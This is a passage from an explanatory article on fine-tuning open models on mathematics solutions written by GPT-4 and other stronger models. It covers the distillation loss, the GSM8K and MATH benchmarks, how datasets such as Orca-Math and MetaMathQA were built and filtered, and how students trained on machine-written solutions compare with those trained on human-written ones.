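# Fine-tuning open models on mathematics solutions written by GPT-4 and other stronger models: gains and limits

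## What does it mean to train an open model on a stronger model's solutions?

Developers can make a language model better at mathematics by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions. They have a strong model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, write worked solutions to a collection of problems, then train a weaker model to produce those solutions when given the problems. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student is usually an open model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and train it further. *OpenMathInstruct-1*, by Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, stated in early 2024 that the best open models for mathematics had all been trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT models.

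### From base model to student

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast body of books, papers, websites and code. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. A base model has usually seen plenty of mathematics, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. After a word problem, it may write another problem instead of a solution.

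Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The training set now consists of pairs, a problem x and a solution y, and the objective barely changes: the formulas that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, give for pre-training and SFT differ only in that SFT predicts the tokens of y with x as context. For a solution with T tokens, the SFT loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens:

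loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

Each p is the probability that the student currently gives to the token that the teacher wrote. Suppose the solution is "x = 7", three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of about 1.02. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same loss, because the whole solution has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −log 0.36 is 1.02. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17.

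The training loss sums over the tokens of the response and leaves out those of the problem. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, describes this as the normal rule, with the prompt serving only as context. Every token in the response has the same weight, so "x" and "=" count as much as the 7 in "x = 7", even though a grader will check only the 7. In a solution of two hundred tokens, most of what the student trains on is wording, layout and stock phrases, with a few numbers and decisions in between.

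During SFT, the student predicts each token of the teacher's solution from the teacher's earlier tokens, but on a test it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

### What the teacher's text leaves out

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour, and the term once implied more than copying text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student trained on "soft targets", the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible answers, rather than on one correct label per example. A speech-recognition model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of test frames correctly. A model trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a model that had seen all the data classified 57.0% correctly, compared with 58.9% for one trained on the full set.

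Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to systems that write sentences, in their case translators. One option was to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. The other was to match its probabilities over whole output sequences, which means minimising

−Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where s is the source sentence, q the teacher's probability, p the student's, and the sum runs over every possible translation t. Nobody can compute that sum. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term, the best translation that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. What remains is −log p of that one translation, which is exactly the SFT loss on text that the teacher wrote. The recipe is short: train a teacher, run it over the training inputs, train the student on what comes out.

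The approximation is crude, since the chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Even so, Kim and Rush's best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They also noted that sampling outputs from the teacher can estimate the full sum. Mathematics datasets often come close to this by including several solutions to the same problem.

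When the teacher is a closed model, developers usually run SFT on its responses because they cannot see its internal probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation for proprietary models such as GPT-5. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents a partial exception, an option that returns log-probabilities for the output tokens and for at most five of the most likely candidates at each position, a small fraction of the full vocabulary. Even full probabilities would be awkward to use where teacher and student split text into different tokens.

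### Why mathematics, and which tests

Mathematics became the test case because a program can check the final answer. No comparable test exists for an essay or a piece of advice. Developers use the check twice, first to discard teacher solutions that end in a wrong answer (answer filtering) and later to score the student. The check takes little effort and leaves little to opinion, but it covers only the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

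"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A typical one asks what James paid for five packs of beef, at four pounds a pack and $5.50 a pound. Hired workers wrote the problems and solutions, sometimes starting from suggestions by GPT-3, and other workers solved every problem again as a check. When workers re-solved a sample after corrections, they still disagreed on 1.7% of it, so some problems may be faulty and a perfect score would be somewhat suspect.

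MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each solution gives its final answer in a typeset box, and a model's boxed answer must match it exactly, except for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. On a sample of twenty problems, a student who dislikes mathematics got eight right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got eighteen. The best language model in the paper solved 6.9% of the test set.

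The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for people, with new problems every year. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) holds two versions a year, each with 15 questions to be answered in three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Because the test is so short, a single problem changes a model's score by almost seven percentage points on one version and by more than three on both combined.

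The usual score on all of these is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem each time, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10, or 65%. This formula applies to a single problem, and using it on a benchmark average can give the wrong result. If a model never solves one problem and solves another 20% of the time, its average pass@1 is also 10%, but its average pass@10 is only 45%.

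In practice p is also unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that plugging an estimate of p into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is one minus the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The estimate assumes independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it does not cover a model that reads its first attempt before making a second.

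### A short history

The first training solutions came from people. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the GSM8K training set, and the version with 6 billion parameters (weights) solved 20.6% of the test problems. It solved only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer without working, an early sign of how much the written steps matter. They extended the trend in model size and estimated that reaching 80% would take about 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar projection for MATH and estimated that reaching 40% would take 10^35 parameters.

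Those projections were out of date within two years. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on GSM8K as 92.0%, though OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in its pre-training data. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared that score with 14.6% for LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and listed 42.5% and 2.5% for the two models on MATH. Given that gap, the obvious step was to have closed models write training data for open ones. Several such datasets appeared in 2023 and 2024, including MetaMathQA, whose teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Microsoft's Orca-Math, whose teacher was GPT-4-Turbo. For *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote both the problems and the solutions, which were short Python programs. Fine-tuning on this data raised the GSM8K score of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 44.6% to 68.2%.

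The solutions often called "GPT-4 data" did not all come from GPT-4. Of the five earlier datasets that Toshniwal and colleagues list, MathInstruct, MathCodeInstruct and ToRA used GPT-4 as the teacher, while MetaMathQA and WizardMath used GPT-3.5. Elsewhere in the same presentation, they credit MetaMath to GPT-4. The two teachers were not interchangeable. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 80.8% on GSM8K and 34.1% on MATH in the comparison by Yu, Jiang and colleagues.

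From 2025 the solutions grew longer, because newer teachers write a reasoning trace, with attempts, checks and corrections, before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on such traces from its model R1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the target y as an extensive rationale followed by the final answer, so the same loss is now summed over far more tokens.

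GPT-4 long ago stopped being strong at mathematics by the field's standards. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that xAI's Grok 3 Beta scored 83.9% on the 2024 AIME, and frontier models have since moved from contest problems to proofs of open research problems.

### Three readings of a higher score

If a student model's score on MATH rises from 20% to 60% after training on a teacher model's solutions, there are at least three possible explanations for the gain. They have very different implications for what the student can do beyond that test.

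A model that scores higher on MATH after training on a stronger model's solutions may have learned an answer format. The MATH grader checks only the boxed answer, so a model that finds the right number but leaves it in the middle of a sentence scores nothing. Training that model to box its answers raises its score even if it learns no new mathematics. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) do pick up surface form. Chi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on GPT-5-Chat's replies to everyday chat prompts, once by SFT and once by a method that rewards the student when a second model cannot tell its replies from the teacher's. The SFT student's replies shared more short word sequences with the teacher's than the other student's did, but they were rated lower for quality. This result may not carry over to mathematics.

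A fine-tuned model may also improve by using abilities it already had. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, can miss much of what a model can do. The code model of Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of its programming problems in one attempt and 70.2% within a hundred. A base model with a similar gap could gain a lot just by producing its better solutions more often. When Cobbe and colleagues trained on human solutions, the share of problems solved in one guess kept rising as they repeated the training data, but the share solved within a hundred guesses peaked in the first few passes and then fell sharply.

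The most ambitious account is that the student gained new abilities, so that it solves problems the base model would not solve in any reasonable number of tries. Yu, Guo and colleagues take this view of long traces, writing that training on them leads a model to capture "genuine problem-solving mechanics rather than exploiting surface-level correlations". They make this claim in their definitions, without an experiment to support it. Testing it takes some care, because a model given many tries can reach the right answer by luck. A program that guessed integers from 0 to 999 at random would hit the answer to a given AIME problem within a thousand tries 63% of the time.

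The three accounts are compatible. One dataset can teach a student to box its answers, make it more consistent on algebra it already got right some of the time, and give it a technique it lacked. A single accuracy figure combines these gains with any that come from test problems leaked into the training data.

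## How is a mathematics dataset made with GPT-4?

Developers have a model write new problems based on existing ones, have GPT-4 solve all of them, discard some of the results and train the student model on the rest. Deciding what to discard is the hard part, because a newly invented problem has no trusted answer to check against. *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage for its set of about 200,000 grade-school word problems.

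### Orca-Math, from seeds to solutions

Mitra and colleagues collected 36,217 existing problems, drawn only from the training and validation sets of eleven public datasets, including GSM8K, to use as seeds.

Most of the new problems were made by having a model rewrite a problem and its answer as a plain statement, then hide each number in turn and make finding it the new question. In one example from the prompt, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 altogether. Hiding the 48 creates a problem where the total is given and the answer is how many she sold in April. Hiding the "half" makes the answer the ratio of April's sales to May's, and hiding the 72 restores the original problem. This method produced 120,445 problems, a little over three per seed problem, all of which keep their seed's story.

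A further 37,157 problems are harder versions of existing ones. A model in the role of "Suggester" proposes ways to complicate a problem, and an "Editor" writes the new version. In the paper's example, Joanne collects coins from a fountain for four hours. After one round of editing there are two fountains. After another there are four fountains and eight hours, and each fountain has its own rule for how the number of coins changes. The final version is flawed because Fountain B yields 30 coins in the first hour and five fewer in each hour after that, so Joanne collects minus five coins in the eighth hour. The team ran two rounds per problem and dropped any problem whose GPT-4-Turbo solution was longer than 1,800 characters. This filter does not check correctness.

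The last 6,216 problems come from DMath, another collection of word problems. From its 7,943 training problems, the team kept those where GPT-4-Turbo's answer exactly matched the listed one. This excluded the other 22%, though some of those answers may have been right but in the wrong form.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote one solution for every problem in the set, including the seeds. Mitra and colleagues describe no check against known answers for the 97% of the data that comes from outside DMath. They could have checked the number-hiding problems with little extra work, since the hidden number is usually the answer. The check would have needed some care because the two can differ. In Natalia's problem, the hidden word is "half", but the answer, the ratio of April to May, is two.

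Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) later filtered 153,314 of the Orca-Math problems for *Big-Math* and kept 83,215. Their filters flagged 18,375 for having several parts and 8,286 as near-duplicates in meaning. They also dropped problems if neither of two Llama 3.1 models reached the listed answer, in 64 attempts by the small model or five to eight by the large one. They wanted problems for reinforcement learning, which need a single answer that a program can check, so many of the rejected problems may have been good enough for supervised fine-tuning.

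### Training the student on Orca-Math

The student was Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. These are its GSM8K scores after different amounts and kinds of training:

| Training | GSM8K, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| One pass of SFT | 79.91% |
| Two passes of SFT | 81.50% |
| Three passes of SFT | 80.44% |
| One pass of SFT, then DPO | 84.23% |
| One pass of SFT, then KTO | 85.06% |
| One pass of SFT, then KTO, then DPO | 84.91% |
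| One pass of SFT, then KTO twice | 86.87% |

Nearly all of the benefit of SFT came in the first pass. The student model solved 14 fewer of the 1,319 test problems after three passes than after two. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a student gains much from training on the same solutions again.

The larger gains came from training on the student's own attempts. After one pass of SFT, the student answered each of the 200,000 problems four times, and GPT-4 compared its final answers with the teacher's. Preference training then made the matching solutions more likely and the others less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of one good and one bad solution, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each solution. The best student went through this twice, making new attempts the second time.

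When Mitra and colleagues used only the teacher's solutions as the good examples, leaving out the student's own correct ones, the scores after DPO and after KTO both fell by 2.27 points. On about 80,000 problems, all four of the student's attempts were right, so the team used wrong solutions from other problems as the bad examples. Leaving those problems out barely changed the KTO score but lowered the DPO score to 60.73%.

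Some labels may be wrong because the teacher's answer is always treated as correct. If GPT-4-Turbo got a problem wrong and the student got it right, training pushed the student away from the right answer. This evidently happened too rarely to stop the score from rising. Five or six points of Orca-Math's 87% came from the preference training, so the whole score can't be attributed to GPT-4's solutions.

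### Other ways to make new problems

MetaMathQA is nearly twice as large, with 395,000 items, and its teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Yu and colleagues built it from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. About 155,000 items are new solutions to the original problems, and another 130,000 have rephrased problems. For example, the question "How much did he pay?" in the GSM8K problem about James's beef becomes a request for the total amount he paid.

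The remaining 110,000 items are backward questions, which give the answer to a problem and ask for a number hidden from it, similar to the hidden-number questions in Orca-Math. For example, James buys x packs of beef at four pounds each and $5.50 a pound, and the total is $110. What is x? Half of these questions state the answer as part of the story ("He paid 110"). The other half keep the original question and add a sentence that gives its answer and asks for x. The second form has an advantage on complicated problems, where a model may make mistakes when rewriting the question as a statement.

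Yu and colleagues knew the right answer to every question and kept only the solutions that ended in it. A rephrased question should have the same answer as its original, and the answer to a backward question is the number they had hidden. The filter therefore catches faulty rewrites as well as faulty solutions, since either usually changes the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76.30% of the rephrased questions correctly, compared with 80.74% of the originals, so rephrasing probably spoiled only a few.

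Much of this data is repetitive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing*, cut MetaMathQA to 204,000 items by capping the number of solutions per question. Mistral-7B scored 26.4% on MATH after training on the smaller set, only slightly below the 28.2% it scored after training on the full one. When they asked GPT for ten new problems similar to a seed problem, it tended to write several that were almost the same, so they asked for three instead.

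One method starts with a seed problem. GPT-4 writes a new problem that contains the seed as a step, along with a solution, and the new problem becomes the seed for the next round. Adding the problems and solutions from three rounds to the other training data raised Mistral-7B's MATH score from 31.5% to 34.4%.

*WizardMath* (2023) uses a method it calls instruction evolution to make questions harder or easier. Upward evolution adds constraints or reasoning steps to a question, while downward evolution writes an easier question, sometimes on a different topic. The teacher differs between versions of the paper. In the original, an early WizardLM model rewrote 15,000 solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems, and ChatGPT judged the steps of the student's work. In the later revision, GPT-4 evolved the questions and wrote the solutions. Removing questions too close to the test sets left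 about 418,000 solutions.

The revised paper also gives scores by round. Mistral-7B trained on the original human-written data scored 59.7% on GSM8K and 15.1% on MATH. Adding two downward rounds raised these scores to 74.5% and 34.7%, while adding three upward rounds instead raised them to 78.6% and 42.5%. All five together gave 81.2% and 46.2%. Harder questions helped more, but a single round of easier ones doubled the MATH score, which suggests that difficulty is not the only factor. Each round also added more data and mixed GPT-4's solutions with human ones, so these figures do not separate the effect of evolution from the effects of having more data and a different author.

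All of these teams finished the dataset before training the student on any of it. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, used the student to choose seed problems as training went on. In each round they picked the 1,000 seeds where the student was least sure of its answer, had the teacher (GPT-4o in most of their tests) write a new problem from each, and retrained the student on all the problems generated so far. For the same number of generated problems, this worked better than making the whole set in advance, presumably because hard seeds tended to produce hard new problems. Asking a large model to judge which seeds were worth using cost more and did worse.

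### Solutions in prose and in code

A language model may make a mistake when it multiplies two long numbers in prose. If it writes a short program instead, the computer does the multiplication. But programs are little help with logic puzzles or abstract algebra, so two teams working with GPT-4 in 2023 combined programs with prose.

Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) built MathInstruct, the dataset in *MAmmoTH*, by mixing solutions written by humans and by models. It has 260,000 items from 13 sources, some with prose solutions and some with programs. By the paper's figures, humans wrote the solutions to about 142,000 items, GPT-4 to about 84,000 and a Llama model to 28,000. Yue and colleagues ran each program GPT-4 wrote and kept it if the result matched the known answer. But about 52,000 of GPT-4's 84,000 solutions are in prose, and the paper marks these as unvalidated.

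LLaMA-2-7B averaged 32% over nine tests after training on only the prose solutions, 41% after training on only the programs, and 47.9% after training on both. The programs led to a higher score than the prose even though there were well under half as many of them. Part of the combined score comes from the testing method, in which the model first wrote a program and then answered in prose if the program would not run.

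*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) combines prose and code in the same solution. GPT-4 writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a program, receives the program's output and continues, for up to three rounds. The training loss covers the sentences and programs but not the output, since the student model will not have to generate it.

For ToRA, Gou and colleagues used only problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so they could check every answer. GPT-4 tried each problem once. If it failed, it got ten more attempts, and the team kept up to four correct ones. This produced correct solutions for 98.2% of the GSM8K problems and 83.1% of the MATH problems, 16,000 solutions in all. Code Llama 7B scored 40.2% on MATH after training on this set, and 33.4% after training on all of MathInstruct, which is sixteen times as large. Some of the difference comes from the format, since the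 ToRA model could see a program's output and try again.

They then enlarged the set without GPT-4. Students trained on the 16,000 solutions attempted every training problem 64 times and produced 233,000 distinct correct solutions. The team also used the wrong attempts, because they assumed that most go wrong only halfway through. They cut each attempt off at every line and had a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model finish it, which yielded another 69,000 correct solutions. Training on a sample of these new solutions along with the GPT-4 set raised the 7B student from 40.2% to 44.6%. A version with programs but no prose scored 36.8%.

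### Three ways to filter, including none

When a problem's answer is known, the filter compares it with the final answer in each generated solution. This works well, but it leaves the dataset with too many problems that are easy for the teacher. GPT-4 failed to solve 16.9% of the MATH problems in eleven attempts, so the ToRA data contains no solutions to them, although a student model could probably have learned the most from those problems.

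An invented problem has no known answer to check solutions against. One substitute is to have a model solve the problem again and see whether the answers agree. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo solve problems that GPT-4 had written and kept its solutions only when they matched GPT-4's answer. They kept GPT-4's own solutions either way. A majority vote extends this check to more attempts by sampling several solutions and accepting the most common answer.

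The arithmetic looks encouraging. Suppose that a teacher solves a problem 70% of the time and makes three independent attempts. At least two are right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Five votes give 83.7%, and with enough of them the result approaches certainty.

This holds only if the teacher really has a 70% chance on each problem. A teacher can also average 70% by always solving seven problems in ten and always giving the same wrong answer to each of the other three. Voting then leaves accuracy at 70%, however many votes are taken. Voting can also lower accuracy. If the teacher gives one particular wrong answer to a problem 70% of the time and the right one 30%, the majority of three votes is right only 21.6% of the time, and every further pair of votes lowers that. A developer who keeps only problems with strong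 agreement will keep these wrong answers, confident that they are right.

Such errors are common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models repeat the same wrong answer across samples about as often as smaller ones, or more often. For small models on hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting over 64 samples does worse than a single attempt on most problems, and that neither the level of agreement nor the model's token-by-token uncertainty identifies those problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so voting is least reliable on the hard problems where a developer most needs it. Adding a different model, as Liu and colleagues did, should help with mistakes particular to one model, but not with mistakes that models share. Albalak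 and colleagues acknowledge that their own filter has this limit, since the models may agree with a listed answer because both reflect a common mistake.

Errors in GPT-4's solutions may do less damage than they seem to. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson and Huang, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote. Wrong labels did harm only to the extent that they pushed the model in the same direction across many problems. In the five models measured, the errors mostly cancelled out, though training on true answers still gave better results. Copying a teacher's full solution is a different kind of training, so the result may not apply, but the distinction between repeated and isolated errors seems useful. A student model is more likely to learn a mistake that GPT-4 makes repeatedly, such as misreading "half as many" wherever the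 phrase appears, than an isolated one, such as miscounting Joanne's coins.

*Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company Mistral, uses voting to check the problems. If most of a model's samples agree on an answer that contradicts the listed one, the filter removes the problem on the assumption that the listed answer is wrong. This assumption is often reasonable for scraped data, but the filter also removes sound problems that the model consistently gets wrong.

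The remaining option is to use no filter, as in most of Orca-Math, the unvalidated part of MathInstruct and the evolved questions of the revised *WizardMath*. The student then trains on whatever the teacher wrote, including solutions to problems that make no sense. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults in machine-written problems into bad wording, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations. The problem with Joanne's minus five coins would belong in the last group.

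Strong models are only moderately good at weeding out faulty problems. Liang and colleagues mixed 2,000 faulty problems with 2,000 sound ones, and GPT-4o classified about 72% of them correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best models reached about 76%. Judging solutions is no easier, although the accuracies are higher. On the grade-school part of their test, 637 of the 800 solutions are correct, so approving every solution would score 79.6%. GPT-4o scored 80.75%, and the best model scored 82.4%.

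### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a perfect answer filter lets through the kind of flawed solution that Cobbe and colleagues warned about. For example, a student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but the solution would pass any of the answer checks above because the answer is right. SFT would then train the model on the invalid method too.

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are more of a problem on hard questions. Suppose this happens in 2% of attempts. On an easy problem that the teacher also solves properly 90% of the time, about one in 46 solutions that pass the filter is flawed. On a hard problem that it solves properly only 2% of the time, half are. Giving the teacher extra attempts at problems it has failed, as Gou and colleagues did, improves the coverage of hard problems but lets in more flawed solutions.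 Multiple-choice problems are worse, because someone guessing among four options will pick the right one at least once in four tries 68% of the time. Albalak and colleagues removed such problems or rewrote them as open questions for this reason.

Running a program rules out slips of arithmetic, but a wrong equation can still produce the right number.

Catching bad steps takes much more work than checking answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found models of limited use for catching them and had people read the solutions line by line. Its annotators rejected, among other things, solutions that jump to the final answer without justifying it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) looks at solutions from one small Qwen model that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and sorts them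 into six types. In a "Miracle Step", the right result appears without any link to the earlier work that the annotators could follow. Both papers examined what models write when they solve problems, and neither counted such steps in the GPT-4 datasets.

A cheaper option is to train a separate model to score each step. *WizardMath* gives the example of a solution that adds up the animals on a farm and in a zoo but forgets the zoo's 20 sheep. A model trained to score whole solutions rated it 0.89 out of 1. The step-scoring model gave the early steps more than 0.9 and the faulty sum 0.11. Reinforcement learning raised a Mistral-7B student's score on MATH from 48.1% to 49.6% when the whole-solution model supplied the reward, and to 52.7% when the step-scoring model did.

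## Are machine-written solutions better training data than human-written ones?

Open models of 2023 and 2024 that were trained on solutions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a larger open model usually outscored those trained on human solutions to the same problems, often by ten points or more. In several tests, they scored higher even when every machine-written solution ended in a wrong answer. Some newer models, which already do well on math benchmarks, gain little or nothing when machine-written solutions replace human ones.

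### The same problems with different authors

While building MetaMathQA, Yu, Jiang and colleagues ran an early comparison of human solutions with ones written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 7,473 solutions to GSM8K training problems in each case. The model scored 41.6% on the GSM8K test after training on human solutions, 52.2% after training on correct GPT-3.5 solutions, and 43.6% after training on GPT-3.5 solutions whose final answers were all wrong.

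The 10.6-point gap between the two correct sets is far too large to be chance. The wrong solutions beat the human ones by two points, but that is only 26 test problems, so it is safer to say that they did about as well. The wrong solutions also can't cover the training problems evenly, because GPT-3.5-Turbo gets about four in five of those problems right and its mistakes presumably come mostly from the harder ones.

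Many of the mistakes are small. In one problem, Tonya enters a hamburger-eating contest where each hamburger weighs 4 ounces and last year's winner ate 84 ounces. GPT-3.5 divides 84 by 4 and answers 21, but that would only tie, and she needs 22 to win. Training on that solution does little harm to a student model.

A teacher model can also write many solutions to each problem. LLaMA-2-7B reached 59.6% when trained on 80,000 GPT-3.5 solutions, about eleven per problem, and 64.4% with all 240,000 GSM8K items in MetaMathQA, which include rephrased and backward questions. Extra solutions soon stopped helping much. Adding 20,000 more to the 80,000 raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding 20,000 backward questions raised it by more than two.

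Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human-written solutions with ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat, both already trained to answer questions. Before fine-tuning, Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K. Training on human solutions to 1,000 problems raised its score to 43.4%, compared with 58.6% for Claude's solutions and 59.7% for GPT-4's. Llama's score rose from 35.0% to 36.4% with human solutions and to about 43% with either model's.

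The human solutions barely helped these student models, although the full human set raised LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, from 14.6% to 41.6%. One possible reason is that a base model still has to learn to answer questions at all, and human solutions are good enough for that. A chat model can already answer questions, so training on human solutions may mostly change its style.

Training on human-written solutions can lower a model's score on a different benchmark. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on human solutions to 1,000 algebra problems from MATH. Training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems instead raised it from 41.3% to 55.3%. Llama's GSM8K score after algebra training was highest with human solutions, at 36.0%, compared with 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's.

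Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o as one of their teachers and added a useful condition. GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in its own words, with instructions to leave the logic alone. Each student trained on up to 1,000 solutions, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| Test and student | Human solutions | Human solutions reworded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's own solutions |
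|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 62.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| MATH algebra, Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| MATH algebra, Llama 3 | 40.4% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| MATH algebra, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

For Mistral and Llama 3, rewording closes between a quarter and a half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from what GPT-4o does differently when it solves a problem itself, such as which steps it writes out, in what order, and possibly which method it chooses. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) finds that on harder problems that require proofs, 24% of correct model solutions take an approach that appears in none of the human solutions collected. Grade-school arithmetic problems can be solved in fewer distinct ways.

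Whether the solutions come from humans or GPT-4o makes little difference to Qwen2.5's scores. Its limited room to improve on GSM8K can't be the whole reason, because on MATH geometry it scored only 66.7% with human solutions and 67.9% with GPT-4o's. Ren, Chen and Liu found that the choice of solutions matters little on tasks where a model does barely better with 1,000 training examples than with 100. Such a model may have already learned most of what this kind of data can teach it.

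### Flawed machine solutions against correct human ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, looked harder at the odd result with wrong answers. Their main teacher was Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google. It attempted each training problem 64 times, and where possible the team picked one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. They trained base models on each set and on the human solutions, then recorded the best test score that each student reached:

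| Test and student | Human solutions | Gemma solutions, wrong answers | Gemma solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |

The GSM8K gaps are large, though each training set had only 594 solutions because the teacher made few mistakes. The MATH results are weaker than they look because the test has only 500 problems, so a two-point gap is ten problems, and using each student's best score favors erratic runs. By average score, Llama did worse on MATH when trained on wrong answers (15%) than on human solutions (17%), and Qwen did best with human solutions.

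A wrong final answer is also weak evidence of bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and found only minor faults in six. Of ten with right answers, four had seriously flawed reasoning. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are 9 ways to do this. One Gemma solution reaches 9 by counting the same case three times, 3 + 3 + 3. Another splits the problem into the correct cases but miscounts two of them and gets 15. Filtering by final answer would keep the first solution and discard the second.

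To test the effect of very bad reasoning, the team asked Gemma for solutions that were wrong throughout. One problem asks how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. After training only on solutions like this, Gemma-2-2B scored 8% on MATH, less than half its score after training on human-written solutions. It scored 18% when the wrong solutions made up a quarter of the data and 14% when they made up half, with solutions with correct answers making up the rest.

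So the student models could still learn from solutions with slips, and from a modest share of nonsense, but most of the reasoning had to be sensible. A smaller test by Ren, Chen and Liu fits this. About 8% of the GSM8K solutions from an older version of GPT-4 had wrong answers, and removing them lowered Mistral's score from 59.7% to 58.7% and Llama 3's from 79.9% to 79.1%.

### Is it the wording, the detail or the number of solutions?

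The number of solutions explains part of MetaMathQA's success, but it can't explain the gap between machine-written and human-written sets of the same size. The two main possible explanations for that gap are that machine-written solutions spell out more steps and that their wording is more predictable to other models.

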